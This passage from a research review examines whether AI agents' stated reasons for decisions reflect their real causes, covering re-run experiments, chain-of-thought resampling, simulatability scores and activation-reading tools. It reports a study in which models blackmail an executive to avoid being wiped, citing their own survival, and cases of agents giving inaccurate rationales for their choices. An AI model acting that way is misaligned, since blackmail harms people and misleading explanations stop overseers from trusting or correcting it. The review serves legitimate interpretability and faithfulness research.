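Even ten runs per condition would probably have been enough to detect the effect of the failed check, since the effect was 0.73 and the margin would have been 0.30. Detecting small effects takes far more runs. Narrowing the margin for the loss-spike worry from 0.16 to 0.05, for example, would take about 420 runs per condition.

The formula for the margin is also unreliable when a decision recurs in nearly every run or almost none. If the decision recurred in all 40 runs of both conditions, the formula would give a margin of zero, which is far too precise for so few runs. Shah uses Wilson intervals for single rates, which avoid this problem. For 40 out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from about 91% to 100%.

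A restored session may also differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The copies were byte-for-byte identical to the saved states and used the same random seed as the original run. Yet 9 of them behaved differently from the original when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 did when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

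Five copies of the same state always agreed with one another, even when they all differed from the original. A team should therefore compare a restored session with the original, not just with other copies. In another environment, restoring the database files silently had no effect until the researchers also reset a cached version in memory.

Exact repetition is often impossible with a model that runs on a company's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one such model with the same seed, none of four responses matched the earlier ones. A model they served themselves reproduced all 34 responses. A team can compare rates without identical responses, as long as the restored agent makes the decision about as often as the original agent would have. It's also sensible to alternate between conditions, instead of finishing one before starting the next, in case the company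 changes something partway through.

Some tools can't safely run again because they send emails or spend money. Shah uses simulated tools and doesn't cover real side effects. In the warm-up case, the team could run the real check and stop each session when the agent submits a configuration that passes, so no training would be needed.

If the original model is no longer available, re-running the check with its successor gives only weak evidence about the original, because the two may respond differently. The team then has to rely on the transcript and on the tests for human decisions described below.

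### Experiments on a model's written reasoning

Agents often state a reason in their chain of thought before acting, and researchers can measure whether such sentences affect the outcome. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a model generate the rest of its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it, then compared the final answers. They discarded cases where the model replaced the missing sentence with one that meant much the same. On ten difficult maths problems, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations, which often carried out a plan the model had already made.

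Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used this method to test a stated motive. They gave four openly available models a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company is about to wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and regenerated the text 100 times from each sentence. They measured a sentence's importance as

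importance = D(outcomes without the sentence ‖ outcomes with it)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

Models often repeat an idea later in their reasoning, which would hide the effect of removing it once. Macar and colleagues therefore kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer appeared. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, sooner than any other type. Removing them barely changed the outcomes, producing a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no decision with even odds, a divergence of 0.002 is a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence.

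Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were mostly post-hoc rationalisations. But the emails about the planned wipe were still in the prompt, so the experiment tested only the effect of saying that survival matters. Testing the effect of the threat would require removing it from the emails. Keeping only the runs in which an idea never returns may also select runs that differ in other ways. The researchers call the result a null finding and don't consider it definitive, partly because a model's internal reasoning may not match what it writes.

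They also found that inserting handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning hardly changed the rate of blackmail. When they instead regenerated the text until the model produced a similar sentence itself, the effects were much larger, and for some types of sentence blackmail stopped entirely. A team that wants to change an agent's reasoning should therefore regenerate it, because a sentence the model wouldn't have written may have little effect. This is less of a concern when editing files and tool outputs, which come from outside the model.

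Sometimes there is no single sentence to remove. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a planted hint and copied it into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no sudden jump at any one sentence, because the hint had slightly biased many steps.

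Changing the input is a better way to test such an influence. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. The model chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man 74% of the time and never mentioned gender in its explanations. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, the model chose the 26-year-old, now a man, 30% of the time. Rival reasons should therefore include some that nobody has stated. For a coding agent, these might be the order of the options in a file or a default value in an example.

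### Project Ariadne and the trouble with planting false reasoning

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) inserted false reasoning instead of removing a stated reason. An agent based on GPT-4o answered a question, and another model rewrote the first step of its reasoning to contradict the original. The agent then continued from the altered step, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how similar the new answer was to the old one. Khanzadeh counted a nearly unchanged answer as a violation of faithfulness. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for maths. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, but the agent still gave essentially its original answer.

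The size of the experiment is unclear. The paper describes a set-up with 500 questions, but its discussion reports an audit of 30 chains of thought with an overall violation rate of 76.7%, or 23 out of 30. The three category rates can't come from those 30, because rates of 92%, 96% and 20% require at least 12, 23 and 5 questions, a total of 40. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The experiment altered only the first step of one agent's reasoning.

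A bigger problem is how to interpret the results. Khanzadeh observes that the agent often identified the contradiction in later steps and returned to its original position. In those cases, the later reasoning may well have determined the answer, and the agent was right to reject a false premise. The high rates for factual questions are good evidence that one false sentence rarely overrides the facts a model has learned, but much weaker evidence that its stated reasoning has no effect on its answers.

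*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports an experiment that separates these two possibilities. A model trained to judge actions in a simulated household chose one action from each of 400 pairs. When the researchers inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action, the trained model followed it 28.25% of the time, compared with 81.75% for the original model. But when they prevented the trained model from writing any reasoning, its accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75%. So a model can resist false reasoning and still benefit somewhat from its own, although Ariadne's measure would have rated the model less faithful after the training.

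Other models follow whatever reasoning they are given. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), replacing the reasoning of a model that navigates physical space cut its score for navigation decisions from 72.14% to 11.84%. Plausible but wrong reasoning caused a similar drop, which suggests that the model wasn't just copying words like "right" from the text. The paths it planned changed much less, with the average error rising from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The influence of written reasoning therefore varies between models and between tasks for the same model.

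### Checking an explanation against exact answers

It is simpler to check whether the facts in an explanation are true. Suppose a language model explains that an agent moved right because moving left leads to a trap. Given a complete mathematical description of the environment, a program called a model checker can calculate the exact probability of ending up in the trap.

In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) used this method to test three models in seven small environments, including a slippery grid and the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. They asked questions such as which action was best and whether any of several positions was a dead end, favouring cases likely to be difficult. Qwen3.5 scored 0.85 on average and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70. The much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, below the 0.51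 scored by random answers.

These scores measure whether a model understands the environment well enough to explain decisions in it. The questions were about the best possible behaviour, not how any particular agent chose, so the scores don't show whether the model gives an agent's real reasons. Gross and Spieker argue that a model has to get such facts right before it can explain a decision faithfully. This is usually sensible, but an agent can act on a mistake. If it moved right because it wrongly predicted a trap on the left, a faithful explanation has to mention the predicted trap, even though it doesn't exist.

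Design decisions rarely come with a complete mathematical description, but a team can still test whether a stated reason is true separately from whether it drove the decision. The team could train with a 500-step warm-up to see whether the loss spikes. If it does, "to prevent loss spikes" is a good argument for the longer warm-up, but the agent may still have lengthened the warm-up because of the check.

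### Decisions that people made

People remember a decision and how it turned out, so nobody can restore them to the moment before it. A team could give other engineers the same problem with one reason removed, but that would show what engineers tend to do, not why these particular ones chose as they did. What remains is indirect evidence:

| Question | What the answer can show | How it can mislead |
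|---|---|---|
| Did someone write the reason down before the decision? | If so, at least one person had it in mind at the time. | People can mention a reason without acting on it, or act on one that they never write down. |
| Did the cited result exist by then? | If not, that result can't have caused the decision. | Someone may have seen early figures or made a good estimate. |
| Did the team follow the same reason in similar cases? | If so, the reason probably affects what the team does. | The cases may differ in other ways, and there may be very few. |
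| Did the team judge the alternatives by it? | If so, it was a criterion for choosing and not just praise for the winner. | An obvious constraint can rule out an option without a formal comparison. |
| Do the people involved give the same reason separately? | If they also agree on details missing from the documents, they probably remember the same events. | They may all have adopted the official explanation since. |

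Dates are the most useful of these because they can rule a reason out. A commit's author can set its date to anything, but the time a platform such as GitHub received it is harder to fake. Dates can also support a stated reason. For example, Marin's team cited two stable earlier runs as its reason for leaving out QK-Norm, and a reader could check whether both came before the 32B run.

Comparing the decision with similar ones made by the same team comes closest to re-running it, because the stated reason varies while the team stays the same. It's best to choose the cases before looking at what the team decided in them, because otherwise it's easy to find a few that fit the stated reason.

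The invented team chose a 3B model for laptops, supposedly because a 7B model "won't fit". If the reviewer wrote that comment two days before the decision, at least one person was thinking about memory beforehand. If the memory measurements in the experiment log are dated a week after the decision, they can't have caused it. But the reviewer could have estimated the requirement without them, since a 7B model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

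Suppose that the same team later put an image model with the same memory requirement on the same laptops. This makes the stated reason less convincing, unless the team had freed up memory in the meantime. Someone should then ask the engineer and the product manager separately, using an open question and warning them that the pull request may be wrong. If the engineer remembers the memory limit and the manager remembers the launch date, both may be right, because people can agree on a choice for different reasons. The summary should report both reasons.

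## Whether a model's self-explanations and internal states reveal its reasons

Reviewers can ask an agent about a decision it has made. This takes far less work than re-running the session, and the model might have information that nobody else has. Engineers with access to the network can also read its activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, to look for reasons the model never wrote down. Either method is worth using only if it reveals more than the transcript does.

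### Measuring what an explanation adds

Simulatability is how well an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs. In the warm-up example, someone who believed the pull request would expect the agent to lengthen the warm-up even without the configuration check, but not without the worry about loss spikes. In the invented re-runs, the agent lengthened the warm-up without the worry but not without the check. "To prevent loss spikes" therefore has poor simulatability, while a summary that mentioned the failed check would have helped the observer predict what the agent did.

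*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a score. A model answers a question and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and guesses how the first model will answer a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is how much the explanation improves the predictor's accuracy, averaged over many questions.

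A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can't gain more than 10 percentage points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A normalised gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they misled the predictor. With explanations from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the gain is 0.0955 / 0.275, or 34.7%.

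### The positive case

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven datasets. The tasks included deciding whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon quit, and which pedestrians a car should spare. Each question described a real row from a table of data, and the altered question described another real row that differed in at most two features. This gave 7,000 pairs of questions. Five models served as predictors.

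All 18 models had a positive normalised gain, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, whose explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations are imperfect but contain information about how models decide, so researchers shouldn't discard them.

Some results were much worse than these averages. The normalised gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men, when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the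 women, it swerved. A design document that repeated this explanation would have recorded a rule that the model doesn't follow.

The gain also depends on which predictor uses the explanation. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points, and the other three gained 11 to 12. Without explanations, those three often predicted that the answer would change when it didn't. The explanations roughly halved this error, so part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that none of their predictors was state of the art, so a better one might gain even less.

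### How much of this is self-knowledge

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, no matter which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains, averaged over three models per family.

| Family of the model that answered | Its own explanations | Explanations from other families |
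|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did best in every model family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning that the model wrote before answering, but the Gemma 3 models don't do this and still had an advantage.

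However, the outsiders' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain. Any capable model that saw the question and the answer could have provided most of what the predictors learned. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people explain their own reactions about as well as strangers guess them. A good simulatability score therefore doesn't show that a rationale came from knowledge of the decision, because a well-informed guess can score nearly as high.

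### Asking what would have changed the answer

One can ask a model what would have changed its answer, instead of why it gave that answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to change its answer, and classified the edited version. The researchers counted an edit as faithful if the answer changed.

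Large models were much better at this. On the film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits worked 4% of the time and the largest model's worked 89%.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for a rationale first. The model listed the words it said had caused its answer, then changed only those words. Of the three prompts compared, this one usually produced the smallest edits and the ones that best matched the words human annotators had marked as evidence, ranking first on each measure in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. The researchers conclude that asking for a rationale made the explanations look better but made them less faithful.

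The paper's detailed results support only part of this. In 13 of the 20 combinations, the rationale prompt had a lower success rate than a prompt that kept the original answer in the conversation. But it beat the plain instruction in 11, and the average success rates for these two prompts were almost identical, at 63% and 62%. The clearest harm was to the three largest Qwen models, whose success rates fell on both tasks, by up to 11 percentage points. The abstract is worded more carefully: the rationale prompt "does not consistently improve faithfulness". The results are still a reason to be wary of judging explanations by how sensible they look.

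Flipping the answer is also a fairly weak test. It shows that an edit was enough to change the answer, but not that the edited words were the reason for the original one. For example, praise added to a movie review might outweigh a complaint about the plot without showing how much the complaint had affected the original answer.

The question is still useful for design decisions because the answer is easy to test. A team could ask the warm-up agent what would have had to be different for it to keep 500 steps. The agent might reply that the check would have had to accept 500, or that loss spikes would have had to be harmless. In either case, the team can try a re-run with that change.

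### Whether existing tests suit self-explanations

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that self-explanations are very plausible but of questionable faithfulness, and that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit them. Many of those tests change the input and check whether the answer changes. But a model may answer the same question differently each time, and a change as small as a missing comma can alter its answer. The model may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, or react to unnatural wording left by the edit.

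Neither side replies directly to the other. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the positive case without discussing its results, and they set simulatability aside in a footnote because they see it as rooted in plausibility and faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues published first, but their design meets several of the objections. They used real data instead of artificially edited text. They tried three versions of the prompt with one model on three datasets, and the normalised gain stayed between 26% and 30%. They also estimated how much randomness had limited the scores. For Qwen3-32B, they measured a normalised gain of 35.6%, while a predictor that always guessed the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between the measured gain and a perfect score.

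Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that models have no access to the process that produced their answers. Self-explanations have a small advantage over outsiders' explanations, which is weak evidence against this. Their objection about knowledge from training is also weaker than it looks. If a model's explanation cites certain words as the reason for its answer, but the model gives the same answer without them, the test has detected an unfaithful explanation, as they acknowledge.

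They would rather judge explanations by "actionability", which is whether an explanation helps people make better decisions. But they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Finding causes without asking the model

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, present a system called CHIVE, which looks for the causes of a model's behaviour by experiment. It works in four steps:

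1. **Sample.** The model under study responds 30 times to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. It runs 5 to 15 such experiments.
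4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

A user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses got the range wrong. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, only 1 of 30 responses made the error. Gemma had apparently relied on the names, which sound like limits, instead of the arithmetic.

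Other edits tested rival explanations. The error remained in about 93% of responses when the function appeared without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code wasn't the cause. With the parameters named "upper" and "lower", the error appeared about 57% of the time. Even with a comment explaining what each parameter did, Gemma was still wrong in about 73% of responses.

Karvonen and colleagues find many of CHIVE's explanations compelling but don't treat them as ground truth, because they expect many to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause. They rely only on the measured effects of the edits. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moves the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moves the rate by at most 15. They leave out edits that fall in between.

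CHIVE also found a case where a model gave the wrong reason in its chain of thought. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first on the list, in all 30 responses, and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study similarly overlooked the effect of position. A coding agent that chooses the first library in a list might also cite the library's popularity as its reason.

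### Reading a model's activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools for reading activations:

- An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A **natural-language autoencoder** is a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary language.
- A **sparse autoencoder** splits an activation into a small set of active features, each with a short description.

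A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It had either the transcript alone or up to five calls to one of the tools as well. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B, including repeats with two other predictors. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that changed the behaviour than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

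| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini perform considerably worse. The result was the same when the researchers studied Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, allowed more tool calls, or had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight.

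The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions made the connection explicit for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered. They could also be misleading. In one example, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. In fact, "xqc" was the default value in an unrelated tool's description, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. Opus had predicted this correctly from the transcript alone.

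In earlier studies, similar tools helped auditors look for a secret or an odd habit that researchers had trained a model to hide. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret stands out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt. The causes CHIVE finds are usually in the prompt, where anyone who reads the transcript can see them.

Despite this result, a model's internals may still be useful for finding its reasons. The researchers allowed the tools only to read activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Methods that change activations might therefore work better, as might methods that examine the network's weights or circuits. Nobody knows the best possible score, since some edits may have effects that no one could predict. The test is also only a stand-in for real uses. Anyone who can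 edit the prompt and run the model doesn't need to predict the result from activations. Reading activations would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. The researchers consider their result a bad sign for those harder cases.

### Training models to explain themselves better

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model for simulatability by rewarding it when its chain of thought lets another model predict its answer to an altered question. If the prediction fails, the model rewrites its reasoning until the prediction succeeds, then trains on the new version.

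This worked well for planted hints, such as a user's opinion. Hase and Potts report that detection of when a hint had changed the answer improved by 35 percentage points overall. On one dataset, the share of such cases that a monitor caught by reading the chain of thought rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, gpt-oss-120b was asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut. Before training, it noted the user's view and gave the same answer, but its response didn't state that the view had influenced it. After training, it wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

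On more general questions, accuracy improved by only about 2 percentage points. For two of the four main datasets, this was because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its reasoning became more informative. Training on hints also didn't carry over to general questions, nor did training on general questions carry over to hints. Training on hints barely helped even with hints *against* an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. A model that has learned to disclose when a user's opinion influenced its answer may therefore still not mention that a configuration check rejected its first choice.

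Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their own response. Both improved on new cases, including planted hints, which they had never trained on. On new CHIVE cases they were about as accurate as Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcript. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's responses as well as the other model did, so there was no sign of privileged access. This seems to conflict with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, but the tests were quite different, and other studies of privileged access also disagree.

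Models trained to write full explanations confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. Their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, while explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the positive case differed because its models classified people from a short list of facts, while CHIVE covers mistakes and odd behaviour in open-ended work. Design decisions are closer to CHIVE's cases, particularly because people tend to ask for an explanation when a decision looks odd.

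### From single answers to hours of agent work

None of these experiments tested an agent that works for hours. In CHIVE's main dataset, prompts had at most 8,000 characters and responses had at most 500 tokens (words or parts of words). Only about 9% of the prompts came from datasets with system instructions or tools. A long session contains many more possible influences for a self-explanation to omit and a predictor to account for.

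The tools for reading activations would face the same problem. Five calls to either autoencoder covered at most 160 positions in a transcript, which would be less than 0.2% of a 100,000-token session, so someone would have to know roughly where the decision happened before using the tools. A team that uses a model through a company's servers usually can't read its activations at all.

CHIVE's own method would transfer to long agent sessions, but it would take far more computation. A thorough investigation takes 10 to 15 experiments with 30 responses each, or 300 to 450 responses. For short answers, the investigator costs about $2. Repeating a four-hour session that many times would take 1,200 to 1,800 hours of agent work. Restarting just before the decision takes much less agent time, but can miss influences from earlier in the session.

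Investigators can therefore reasonably use self-explanations to decide which experiments to run. Even for this purpose, the agent that made the decision may have little advantage over other models. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. Each model named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. Likely reasons are easy to generate, so most of the effort should go to testing which one is right.

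A team that regularly re-runs decisions can also measure whether asking the agent to explain them is worthwhile. It could have a predictor guess the results of the re-runs from the transcript alone, from the transcript and the agent's explanation, and from the transcript and an explanation by an unrelated model that has read the same transcript. If the agent's explanation doesn't improve the guesses more than the unrelated model's does, the team can stop asking the agent.
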